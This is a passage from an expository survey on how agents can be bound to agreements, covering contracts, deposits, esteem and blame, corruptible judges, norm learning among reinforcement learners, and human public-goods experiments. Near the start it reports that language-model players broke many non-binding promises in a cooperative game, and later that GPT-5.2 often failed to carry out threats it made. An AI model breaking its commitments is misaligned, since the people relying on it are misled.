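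Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but these promises were not binding. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of them on average, including some they may no longer have had the chips to keep. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In other games, the players could first negotiate one of three kinds of binding contract. The first listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program carried it out. The second transferred some of a player's final points when it reached the goal. Under the third, a separate model read the players' whole conversation before each move and enforced what they had agreed. Players could still make unenforced promises alongside any contract.

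| Agreement | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 77% | 60% |
| Binding list of squares | 89% | 79% |
| Binding transfer of final points | 78% | 62% |
| Binding conversation | 75% | 57% |

Only the list of squares clearly improved on unenforced promises. The conversations did poorly because the players' contracts didn't cover enough, not because of the judge, which was wrong about only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, contracts of both kinds covered about 1.3 squares per player. Players with a list made up some of the difference by agreeing to 1.4 further exchanges per game. Players with a conversation agreed to 0.7, and when they refused to trade, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning 94% of the time.

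Agreeing to transfer points did not enforce the promises. On some boards, one player controlled the squares next to the goal and no longer needed its partner by the end. These players broke 30% of their promises at those squares when they had no contract, and 21% when they had agreed to transfer points.

The proposer had a much smaller advantage than in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, but it still got about 60% of the transferred points even when the two players were in equal positions. On boards where only one player needed help, a binding list of squares raised that player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the other's.

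Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each of the 80 boards. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may write more complete contracts.

### What it takes to bind an agent

In a simulation, the program that calculates the rewards can also collect the fines. Outside a simulation, someone has to be able to take points from an unwilling agent. Jackson and Wilkie mention courts and deposits held by a third party. A and B could each deposit 3 points before they act, and the holder would give a lone defector's deposit to its partner and return any other deposits.

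The holder also needs a reliable record of what each agent did. If the record catches a defector with probability q and wrongly marks a cooperator with probability e, the earlier condition for a punisher that makes mistakes becomes

f × (q − e) ≥ 2.

If the record is right about each agent 90% of the time, a fine of 2.5 is enough to keep both cooperating. When A and B had to punish each other themselves, even rare mistakes gave each a reason to drop the threat. Here mistakes only move points from one agent to the other, so two cooperating agents still average 3 each. But an agent gains the full fine whenever it gets its partner wrongly marked as a defector, so neither agent should control the record.

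### When nobody can see how bound a promisor is

A court can take only what an agent has, and the other party may not know how much that is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate r. The investor puts in an amount i, which costs it i + i²/2, and the borrower gains 2i from the project. The borrower then either repays i + ri or defaults. If the borrower defaults, a court gives the investor everything the borrower owns, worth θ.

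An investor sure of repayment invests i = r, which leaves the borrower with r − r². The borrower would like to offer a rate of ½, but it would then owe ¾ and would default if it owned less than that. If the investor knows θ, a poorer borrower does best by offering the highest rate it would honour.

| What the borrower owns (θ) | Rate if the investor knows θ | Borrower's gain if the investor knows θ | Borrower's gain if θ is hidden |
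|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last column assumes that every borrower is one of these two types. When the investor can't tell them apart, the richer borrower does no better than the poorer one. Suppose both offered a higher rate that only the richer one would honour. The investor would fear default and invest cautiously. The richer borrower could then gain by offering a slightly lower rate, if the investor trusted it. A borrower that planned to default would never pay the interest, so a lower rate would save it nothing and would attract a smaller investment. The investor should therefore conclude that the lower offer comes from someone who will repay. The richer borrower should then make that offer, so the higher rate can't last.

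This relies on a standard assumption that the investor won't attribute an unexpected offer to a borrower who could only lose by making it. Under that assumption, Li proves for a wide class of contracts that every promisor earns what the least committed type would earn if everyone knew its type.

Disclosure helps only if it rules out the least committed type. If a credit rating certified that some borrowers owned at least 0.75, they could borrow at ½, but every borrower within a rating band would still get the terms that suit the band's poorest possible member. The theorem doesn't directly cover A and B, because they act simultaneously, whereas Li's promisor pays someone who has already acted. A and B face a similar problem if neither knows whether the other could pay a fine, and a deposit made before they act would solve it.

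## When are public praise and blame enough?

A deposit works only if someone can hold it. Where nobody can take points from anyone, A and B can still be judged. Suppose they agree to cooperate and, after both have acted, one or more judges (bystanders, or A and B themselves) announce a verdict on each of them. The verdict takes no points away, and in a one-shot encounter no later partner hears of it. Unless other people act on it before the encounter ends, it can deter only an agent that minds blame or enjoys praise for its own sake.

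### How much an agent has to care

Let w be the number of points an agent would give up to be in good standing rather than bad. Judges blame it with probability q if it defects and e if it cooperates. When B cooperates, A expects 3 − we from cooperating and 5 − wq from defecting, so judgement deters A when

w(q − e) ≥ g,

where g is the gain from defecting, 2 in the running example.

The same condition applied to a fine based on an unreliable record, with the fine in place of w. But whoever writes a contract can raise the fine to make up for a poor record, whereas w depends on what the agent cares about. If A values good standing at 1.5 points, even perfect judges can't stop it from defecting to gain 2. A larger audience may help, if A cares how many people think badly of it. Suppose each observer's opinion is worth a tenth of a point to A, and each blames defectors 90% of the time and cooperators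 10% of the time. Then 25 observers are just enough, since 25 × 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.

The table shows how large w must be when judges make mistakes, and what each agent then gets on average if both cooperate.

| Defectors blamed | Cooperators blamed | Smallest w that deters | Average result of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.33 | 2.33 |
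| 70% | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 10 | −1 |

Unlike a mistaken fine, mistaken blame hurts one agent and helps nobody. In the last row, judgement still deters defection, but A and B would be better off with no judges, even if both defected and got 1 point each. When w is just large enough to deter defection, cooperating under judgement is better for them than mutual defection without judges only if judges blame defectors more than twice as often as cooperators.

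Judges should therefore lean towards leniency. Either letting off one defector in five or blaming one cooperator in five raises the necessary w from 2 to 2.5, but only the false blame lowers cooperating agents' payoffs, by an average of half a point each.

The condition stays the same if judges praise whoever they think cooperated and that praise is worth w. A cooperator they misjudge then misses a benefit instead of suffering a loss.

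The judges' standard also affects whether mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If B defects, A gains only 1 by defecting too, so judges who blame all defectors alike can still deter A. But if they excuse an agent for defecting against a defector, A will defect whenever it expects B to.

### What has to be in place

An agent that can change its name may care little about what people think of the old one. Brennan and Pettit (2004) write in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that people online can soften disesteem by switching pseudonyms or using different ones with different audiences. They argue that the desire for esteem still matters online.

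The agent also has to know the judges' standard before it acts. Suppose A thinks the judges will blame defection with probability k and will otherwise blame cooperation, perhaps because they disapprove of the whole agreement. A then expects a gap of (2k − 1)(q − e) instead of q − e. If the judges are right 90% of the time and k is 0.9, w has to be at least 3.1 instead of 2.5. An agreement that says exactly what counts as breaking it removes this doubt, provided the judges apply the same wording.

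Judges can assess only the conduct they see, so if they observe A with probability s and otherwise say nothing, the condition becomes s × w(q − e) ≥ g. For this to hold, an agent that values good standing at 5 points and faces judges who are right 90% of the time must expect them to observe it at least half the time.

If judging takes effort, a self-interested judge will stay silent, just as A would withhold promised praise. Looking at two moves may take almost no effort, but checking a long job for hidden shortcuts takes a lot.

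Some of the conditions philosophers place on appropriate blame also bear on whether blame works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) entry discusses requirements that blame rest on sufficient evidence, which would keep e low, and that it be in proportion to the wrong. It also discusses who is well placed to blame. Hypocritical blame is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, so if A and B both defect, neither can expect the other to take its blame seriously. A bystander avoids that problem but may be told that the matter is none of its business.

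### Opinions that nobody chooses

People can reward and punish each other just by being present, if everyone cares about others' opinions and knows that others are forming them. Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue this in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, in reply to some social theorists who doubted that praise and blame could solve problems of this kind. The theorists asked why people who won't make the effort to keep the streets clean would make the effort to watch each other and hand out praise and blame. Brennan and Pettit call this a pseudo-problem, because people often can't help seeing what others do and form an opinion of it without deciding to.

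Esteem of this sort is credible, unlike A's threat to spend a point, because A doesn't decide at the sanction stage whether to think badly of a defector. A small bribe could stop A from punishing even if punishing took no points, but it can't change an involuntary opinion. Because the opinion is involuntary, a reinforcement learner also has no habit of judging to unlearn.

For the same reason, A can't really promise esteem. Brennan and Pettit point out that if someone offered to think well of you in return for a favour, you would know you were getting only flattering words. A can predict that it will think badly of B if B defects, and it can promise to say so. But A chooses what it says, and it may lie.

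### Verdicts that anyone can buy

A judge who gains nothing from either verdict has no reason to prefer honesty or lying, so a promise of honest verdicts can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but a small bribe can change the verdict. Suppose w is 3, so that B would get 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting and taking the blame. If B gives the judge half a point for a clean verdict, B gets 4.5 instead, and the judge gains half a point by lying.

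Defecting stops being worthwhile for B only when the bribe reaches 2 points, the whole gain from defecting. An honest verdict must therefore be worth at least 2 points to the judge. The agreement now needs something to stop the judge from lying for a bribe of up to 2 points, which is as much as B stood to gain by defecting in the first place.

Judges can be corrupt without taking money, for example by flattering everyone or sparing their friends. If w is 3 and q − e is 0.8, a defector loses an average of 2.4 more points to blame than a cooperator does. Judgement then no longer deters defection if more than one judge in six would clear a defector regardless of the evidence. A judge might also threaten to blame a cooperator unless it pays. If agents have to pay the same amount for good standing whether they cooperate or defect, they have no reason to cooperate.

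Several precautions follow from this arithmetic:

- **More judges.** If nine judges vote, B has to buy five of them. An honest vote then needs to be worth only 0.4 points to each judge. Majority voting also reduces honest mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, reach the right verdict 90% of the time.
- **Judges with no stake.** A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict pays for the effort of judging without favouring either answer. Choosing judges at random after the action stage makes it harder to approach them in advance and less likely that they are B's friends.
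- **Onlookers who can check.** If a judge values its own good name at 4 points and onlookers would catch a lie half the time, it will refuse any bribe below 2. The onlookers don't need onlookers of their own as long as they only form opinions, which nobody can buy.

Learning agents struggle to keep verdicts informative even without bribes. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied ten learners that met in random pairs. Each learner saw whether its partner was currently labelled good or bad, and could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the partner 5. In one version, a randomly drawn third agent then relabelled both players, and gained nothing by doing it well. The learners soon defected against everyone. The labels stopped carrying any information, which made learning to use them even harder.

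Judging agents accurately was not enough either. In another version, a central program applied a rule that game theorists have found good at sustaining cooperation. The program labeled agents good if they cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. The learners did about as badly as when the program labeled everyone bad. Cooperation reached about 40% only when the benefit was ten times the cost.

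Under the central program, replacing two of the ten learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with good partners was enough. When agents had to label each other, filling half the population with fixed agents produced only 30% cooperation among the rest. Anastassacos and colleagues raised this to 80% by also rewarding each learner for how well its policy would do against itself. Three-quarters of the time, the learners then came to label cooperators good and defectors bad. All these labels followed agents to their next partners, so agents had a material reason to care about them that they would not have in a one-shot encounter.

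### Why would a learner care?

Brennan and Pettit treat the desire for esteem as a basic human motive and quote Adam Smith's remark that nature gave people "an original desire to please". They add that esteem depends partly on comparison with others. People think worse of a dog owner who leaves a mess if most owners clean up, and think better of a householder who clears litter from the pavement if hardly anyone else does.

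Suppose esteem is purely comparative, so that an agent's esteem is K times the difference between its conduct (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) and the average conduct. If a share x of agents cooperate, the average is x, so a cooperator gets K(1 − x) and a defector gets −Kx. The difference is always K, so the incentive to cooperate doesn't depend on what others do. But when everyone cooperates, nobody gets any esteem, so a promise of esteem for all who keep the agreement would be empty, and only the prospect of blame would keep agents from defecting. Real esteem is only partly comparative, so some praise would remain even when everyone cooperates.

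Announcing praise in advance may weaken it too. Jon Elster's axiom is that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Brennan and Pettit reply that people rarely act only to impress, so they can still compete for esteem. But when everyone knows that A was promised praise for cooperating, its cooperation is weaker evidence of good character.

A reinforcement learner cares about whatever its reward function counts. One hypothesis is that the human brain's reward function counts approval directly, as it counts pain or food. People would then feel pleasure when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and displeasure when that person thinks badly of them. Imagining the reaction would produce a weaker form of the same reward, which could explain why people sometimes keep agreements that nobody can check. The hypothesis is speculative, and nobody has yet identified the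 brain cells it proposes.

If this is right, w depends heavily on who is judging. The approval of friends and idols would matter most, and that of people who seem unimportant would matter least. A stranger would start close to neutral, so praise and blame might have little effect between agents that meet only once. A person could also escape the displeasure of blame without behaving better, by ignoring the judge or coming to see them as an enemy.

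The hypothesis more easily explains why people follow a standard than why they punish others for breaking it. Punishing a cheat wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Approval could keep people punishing cheats, but something else, such as anger at being harmed, would probably have to start the practice.

A designer can subtract w from an artificial learner's reward whenever a judge blames the learner. Suppose the simple learner from earlier, which keeps one estimate for each action, meets cooperating strangers who all judge it. If w is 3 and the strangers are right 90% of the time, its estimate for defecting settles around 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 and its estimate for cooperating around 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, so it learns to cooperate. Unlike strangers who spend points on punishment, these strangers lose nothing by judging, so they don't learn to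 stop.

However, an owner who wants points has no reason to build an agent that cares about blame. Among cooperators, an agent that gives blame no weight (w = 0) defects and earns 5 points per encounter, while one that cares about blame cooperates and earns 3. If owners copy the agents that score best, they will gradually remove the concern for good standing that makes public praise and blame effective.

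An agent that complies only for esteem also has no reason to comply when nobody is looking. Pettit recalls in the UNC Philosophy Department's *In Honor of Geoffrey Brennan* (2022) that Brennan later had a related worry about the theory. If norms originate in self-interest, perhaps they can appeal only to people's prudence. Guilt could provide a reason to comply unobserved, since it needs no audience. *Norms in Law and Economics* lists guilt, esteem and shame among the incentives that help to keep norms stable.

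### Verdicts that bring sanctioners together

A verdict can also deter an agent that doesn't care about praise or blame, if other people use the verdict to decide whom to act against. Suppose four bystanders each decide whether to shun B before the encounter ends. Each bystander gets 1 point if all four make the same choice and 0 otherwise, and B loses 3 points if all four shun it. As in the closing games described earlier, there are two equilibria, one in which all four bystanders shun B and one in which none do.

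Suppose each of the four bystanders relies on its own judgement, which is right 90% of the time. All four then shun a defector only 66% of the time, because they must all be right at once. B expects to lose 1.97 points by defecting, which is slightly less than it gains. Suppose instead that one judge, no more accurate than the bystanders, announces a verdict that they all follow. They then shun a defector 90% of the time and a cooperator 10% of the time, so B expects to lose 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points by defecting, which is more than it gains.

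No bystander wants to ignore the verdict while the others follow it, even one who thinks the judge got it wrong. This makes the sanction credible, but it is just as credible when the verdict is false.

The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban have proposed that moral condemnation serves to coordinate bystanders in this way. People who witness a dispute have to choose sides. If they always back the stronger party, they give that party power over everyone. If they back their own friends, they may split into evenly matched camps and make the fight worse. If they agree on which actions are wrong and side against whoever did something wrong, they can all choose the same side without always favouring the same person.

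Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles have modelled a different way to coordinate, in which would-be punishers first signal that they are willing to act and go ahead only if enough others have signalled too. This helps when punishing takes less effort from each punisher the more of them there are. Suppose that restraining a defector takes 4 points of effort in total, and that seeing it done is worth 1.5 points to each punisher who takes part. Two punishers would have to put in 2 points each and wouldn't act, but three would put in 1.33 each and would. In their model, groups stay together, so punishers benefit from better behaviour later. In a one-shot encounter, punishers would have to get the 1.5 points from something else, such as anger.

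The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast put the verdict at the centre of their 2012 theory of law. *Altared Environments*, an anonymous draft about AI agents, summarises their model. A "classification institution" sorts all conduct into punishable and not punishable, and everyone knows how it does so. Ordinary people do most of the punishing, which can range from criticism to exclusion from the group. The institution could be an informal consensus, but a group that accepts a single authority, such as a chief or a court, can keep cooperating when its members or circumstances change. People still need a reason to punish. In the bystander example, that reason was the point they got for acting together. Without it, they would have known from the verdict whom to shun but had no reason to do so.

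### Sanctions without rewards

All these theories assume agents that weigh up gains and losses. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect of sanctions without giving agents a reward to maximise. It models a person as something like a large language model that continues a pattern. The person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and does that.

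On this theory, a sanction is information. An observer who sees or hears of someone's disapproval of an act becomes less likely to act that way in a similar situation. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister doesn't hear you and suffers nothing, but your friend learns something about how people in that role should behave. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the theory, defines sanctions as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, without requiring any material loss.

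The theory is mainly about how people treat strangers they may never meet again, so it applies naturally to one-shot encounters. In it, as in Hadfield and Weingast's work, a large enough share of people must classify conduct in the same way. One person's disapproval has little effect if everyone else accepts the conduct. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to maintain established norms and that newcomers learn them by watching whom others sanction.

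This account suits language-model agents, whose behaviour depends on the text they are given. Such an agent might respond to a verdict without having anything that corresponds to w. The judgement condition implies that an agent deterred from taking 2 points will defect if the gain rises far enough. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, and argue that pattern completion can explain those effects too. But their theory doesn't specify how large a gain would lead to defection, which depends on what the agent has learned about situations with higher stakes.

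### Learning from public sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reinforcement learners could develop a shared standard by watching each other sanction. In one of its two games, 16 agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour ripened faster the larger its share of the field, so the group did best by planting only one. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. Planting took time that an agent could have spent eating. The agents therefore had to settle on a colour and discourage free-riders.

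Any agent could zap another at close range. The first zap froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second zap while the mark lasted took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps. Each agent's colour showed what it had last planted, and an agent that had eaten since then might turn grey, which made likely free-riders easy to spot.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent two additions, together called the classifier norm model. The first was a network trained on every zap and every opportunity to zap in the whole group to predict what others would punish. The second was an internal reward for zapping when the network predicted disapproval, with a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not. No outside judge decided which conduct was wrong, so the agents learned this from the group's own punishments.

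Over 20 training runs, groups with these additions usually concentrated more on one colour than ordinary learners did, and the leading colour made up more than half of the berries on average. They also earned more, even after subtracting losses from zaps and excluding the internal rewards. They didn't zap less than ordinary learners, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. They also earned more in ten runs of the other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

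The results varied widely between runs, because the agents amplified whatever pattern of zapping arose by chance early on. Some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. Predicting the group's verdict accurately made the agents consistent with each other, but didn't ensure that their shared standard was good.

When each network in the pollution game learned only from zaps that its own agent had observed, groups did better than ordinary learners but worse than with the full public record. The researchers also had to stop the networks from learning after a certain point, because otherwise the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the networks may have forgotten how to recognise offences that no longer occurred, much as Yang and colleagues suspected of their apple gatherer. Another possibility is that stray zaps against cooperators taught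 the networks to approve of punishing them.

### Posting the rule in public

Agents could learn the standard more directly if someone posted it. *Altared Environments* tested this in a similar berry game, again with 16 learners, half of whom preferred red and half green. Every zap took 10 points from its target. The experiment compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the zapping agent gets | Can agents see the rule? |
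|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | Nothing | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule | +10 for zapping an agent that isn't red, −10 for zapping a red one | No |
| Altar | The same as under the hidden rule | Yes, by visiting a patch in the centre of the map |

The patch, or "altar", showed a red berry. An agent that stepped on the altar kept the image in memory but had to learn for itself that the berry's colour was the one it should not punish.

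Groups with the altar earned the most throughout training, not counting what agents gained or lost by zapping others. Groups with the hidden rule came next, and those with free sanctioning did worst because they never settled on a colour. Trained groups with either version of the rule made their fields more than 95% red. But several agents under the hidden rule were still free-riding or planting other colours, while most agents with the altar had stopped.

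The agents' sanctioning differed more clearly. In both conditions with a rule, they learned to stop zapping agents that had planted red. With the altar, they also zapped more and more of the agents that were breaking the rule. Under the hidden rule, they largely stopped sanctioning, although a correct zap would have earned them just as much. This suggests that a posted standard helps agents keep enforcing a rule as well as learn it. This evidence is preliminary because the altar always showed red, and the draft doesn't test whether agents would follow it if the colour changed.

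In both experiments, a zap materially hurt its target, and agents were rewarded for sanctioning correctly. This reward was part of the game in one experiment and built into the agents in the other. The agents also interacted repeatedly. The results therefore support using public verdicts to coordinate agents that already have a reason to sanction. They don't show that blame alone would deter a learning agent, because none of these agents lost anything from disapproval alone.

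## What have experiments with people found?

The learning agents that kept up their sanctions were rewarded for doing so. People naturally feel anger, guilt and shame, and these feelings might make them carry out sanctions that bring them no material gain. Economists usually test this with a *public goods game*, such as the one Tang and colleagues gave their learners. Members of a group can put tokens into a common pool that pays out equally to everyone, and each member earns the most by contributing nothing, or *free-riding*.

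### Punishing strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student got 20 tokens per period. Every token put in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens. If one gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that student ended with 44, a gain of 12.

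In half of the periods, a sanction stage followed, in which the students saw what each of the others had given and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by a tenth. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Three points were enough to cancel a lone free-rider's gain, and the other three members could assign them for one token each.

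In the "Stranger" sessions, 24 anonymous students moved into new random groups every period, while in the "Partner" sessions, the same four students stayed together for ten periods. Since everyone knew when play would end, the prediction for self-interested players in both was that nobody would punish, so nobody would contribute. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| | No punishment | Punishment possible |
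|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Random grouping sometimes brings the same two people together again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which nobody met anyone twice and everybody knew it. Every encounter was therefore one-shot. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the other Stranger sessions, and people punished free-riders just as heavily, even in the final period. The prediction that nobody would give up tokens to punish was wrong, evidently because many people cared about something besides their own tokens.

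The threat of punishment also raised contributions before anyone had been punished. In one session, strangers played ten periods without punishment, and their contributions sank towards 2 tokens. Contributions jumped in the next period, when the students knew they could now punish each other. A learner that keeps one estimate for each action would have contributed more only after being punished. The students could foresee punishment even though nobody had announced any.

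Judging roughly from Fehr and Gächter's estimates, punishment took at least what a defector gained (s ≥ g), narrowly among strangers and easily among partners. Among strangers, each token that someone gave below the others' average brought about 0.24 extra punishment points. If the others gave 12 tokens each, a person had between 27 and 34 tokens at stake, so holding back a token gained 0.6 tokens but lost about 0.66 to 0.84 through extra punishment. Partners punished harder, at about 0.42 points per token. If the others gave 17 tokens each, a partner lost between 1.3 and 1.7 tokens for each one held back.

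However, punishment gave nobody a reason to contribute more than the average, so a group could settle at almost any level. Partners mostly settled on giving everything, which 82.5% of them did in the last period. Strangers never found a common standard. Their contributions in the last period ranged from 0 to 20, and only 14% chose the most common amount, 15. With an agreement, they could have known which level to expect.

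In the first period, groups that could punish earned roughly 40% less than groups that could not. Partners came out ahead from the fourth period, but strangers only from the ninth, and the gain in the last period was about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. Agents that meet only once have no later periods together to recover an early loss, so they can benefit only if they already expect punishment when they meet, either from experience with other strangers or because someone has announced it.

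### Why people punish

Fehr and Gächter suspected that people punish free-riders out of anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 francs to a project, and to rate their anger from 1 to 7. The average was 5.7 when the rest of the group had given between 14 and 18 francs, and 3.8 when the rest had given only 3 to 7. When the students imagined being the free-rider among generous contributors, they expected the others' anger to reach 6.3. The cases were imaginary, but the answers fit Frank's idea that anger makes threats credible. People who expect others to be angry also have a reason to cooperate before anyone punishes them.

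Another possibility is that people punish to teach the offender a lesson, or because they mistake the one-shot game for a repeated one. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tests both explanations by hiding all punishment until the end of the session. Punishing therefore couldn't improve anyone's behaviour during the session, but people still paid to do it, and they cooperated as much as when they saw the punishments after every period. This counts against both explanations and in favour of a plain desire to punish. The threat also deterred people who had not yet seen anyone punished, as a sanction must in a one-shot game.

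In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001) repeated Fehr and Gächter's experiment and also found that punishment sharply raised contributions. They call the punishment "non-credible", which it would be if the punishers cared only about money.

Nikiforakis added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's design in which people who had been punished could retaliate. Contributions then fell steadily towards complete free-riding, about as fast as without any punishment, both in fixed groups and in groups reshuffled each round. The running example rules out retaliation by making the sanction stage the last one. If agents can still hurt each other afterwards, punishers need some protection. Punishers also need to choose the right targets. In some of the 16 groups of participants that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared around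 the world, people punished cooperators enough to cancel the benefit of punishment.

### Agreements with and without penalties

Fehr and Gächter's students never talked to each other. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements alone, sanctions alone, and one conversation followed by repeated chances to sanction. Groups of eight shared a common resource, like a fishery, from which each member gained by taking more than was good for the group. The same people met repeatedly, for a number of rounds they did not know in advance, and could build reputations, so they had material reasons to cooperate and to punish that A and B lack.

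The table shows how much each kind of group gained from the resource, as a share of the largest possible gain, in the version where members had the most to invest.

| What the group could do | Gain | Gain after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor sanction | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Sanction without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then sanction under a system imposed on them | 85% | 67% |
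| Talk once and choose to have sanctions | 93% | 90% |

Groups with sanctions but no agreement managed the resource somewhat better than groups with neither, but lost more than they had gained to fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose their own penalties lost almost nothing this way because they seldom had to impose any. In equilibrium, a threatened punishment should likewise rarely need to be carried out. Groups that chose sanctions may have been more cooperative from the start, but even groups that talked once and were then given a sanctioning system they hadn't chosen did far better than groups with only an agreement or only sanctions.

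Results from other experiments differ on how much the penalties add. In most earlier work, people got a constant return on each further unit they put into a shared resource. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016), that return was not constant, and punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not people could also make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better, even without punishment. One reason may be that the best plan is harder to find when the return is not constant, so agreeing on one matters more than enforcing it.

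In *Covenants before the swords*, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair gave group members unequal benefits from cooperation. Talking let most groups agree on what each member would contribute, and cooperation and earnings were significantly higher in groups that could both talk and punish. But most agreements were designed for equality rather than the largest total, so groups still earned well below the maximum. Groups used sanctions much less when they talked first. When they could punish before they could talk, the history of punishment made a later agreement less likely. Both results support having people make the agreement before they act, so that they can settle what counts as a breach before anyone has a grievance.

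### Announcing the threat first

In *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) studied threats separately from the other things people say in conversation. Before contributing, each player could announce how heavily they would punish each level of contribution. The announcements were not binding, and players chose their actual punishments after seeing what everyone had contributed.

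Threats significantly raised contributions over repeated periods. They also raised total earnings, but only in the long run. Non-binding announcements should have no effect if everyone is self-interested, but they can help if some people are willing to punish and the others don't know how many such people there are or what would provoke them.

In a further version, players could also punish anyone whose actual punishments differed from the ones they had threatened. People then threatened less, apparently because they could be held to their threats, and cooperation and earnings fell back to what they had been without threats, or lower. Backward induction predicts that the extra stage would make no difference.

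Larger punishments don't necessarily solve the problem either. In a repeated public goods game where each unit spent on punishment took 50 from the target, instead of the more usual 3, people contributed almost everything and rarely punished. They still earned less than they would have without punishment, because the few punishments that did occur took so much from their targets. In theory, a threat this large reduces earnings only if someone carries it out.

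### Promises and threats to a machine

In *Playing Against the Machine*, the economists Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 180 of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, and participants played seven of these repeated games, each with a new partner.

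| Partner and chance to talk | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no talk | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 76% |

In this game, a threat never to cooperate again is enough to sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 35%. Cooperation was therefore already an equilibrium before the players talked, as it was in the stag hunt. The result is good evidence that a single conversation can move people from one equilibrium to another, but it doesn't show whether they would cooperate if there were no next round.

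Anwar and Georgalos also compared what participants said with what they did. Speakers who offered to cooperate as long as their partner did so kept their word in 94% to 98% of the cases that could be checked. Speakers who had threatened to punish followed through in only half of 108 cases after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants keep their promises but are largely bluffing when they make threats.

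Those figures, however, combine both sides' promises and threats, nearly all of which the model made. In the sessions that supplied the 108 cases, GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats and 510 of the 520 conditional offers. The figures therefore describe one language model's behavior much better than people's. They may also overstate how often the model bluffed. Each of the 108 threats came in a chat held after the partner had defected, and the test was whether the speaker defected in the next round. A speaker could have meant to forgive that defection and punish the next one.

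In the chats between people, players made no threats in 932 turns of conversation. Their median message was two words long, and 45% of turns contained a commitment. They cooperated after 85% of the turns with a commitment and 81% of all turns, but the association between commitment and cooperation was not statistically significant. Yet tit-for-tat, which answers each defection with another, best described about 40% of these players. This estimate is rough because few rounds followed a defection, but it suggests that many people who never threaten will still punish. A conditional punishment may therefore be credible between people even if nobody announces it, while an announcement alone gives little idea of whether the speaker will act on it.

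Talking again after a defection also made participants more forgiving. When they could chat with the model before every round, they did not punish 68% of its defections. The model rarely defected first, so this figure comes from few cases, but it is consistent with the concern that a second conversation weakens the threat agreed on in the first.

### Promises with nothing behind them

Some people keep their word even when nobody can tell whether they broke it or punish them for doing so. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, showed this in a game that each pair played once. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. B then chose between taking $14, which left A with nothing, and rolling a die, which gave B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. B earned $4 more by not rolling, and if A got nothing, A could not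 tell whether B had taken the $14 or had rolled and been unlucky.

Without messages, 44% of 45 Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, 67% of 42 Bs did, and the share of As who trusted B rose from 56% to 74%. One explanation is that a promise raises A's expectations and B would feel guilty about disappointing them. Another is that people simply dislike breaking their word. On either account, the promise changes B's payoffs, so that some people gain nothing or end up worse off by defecting, even though it earns them $4 more.

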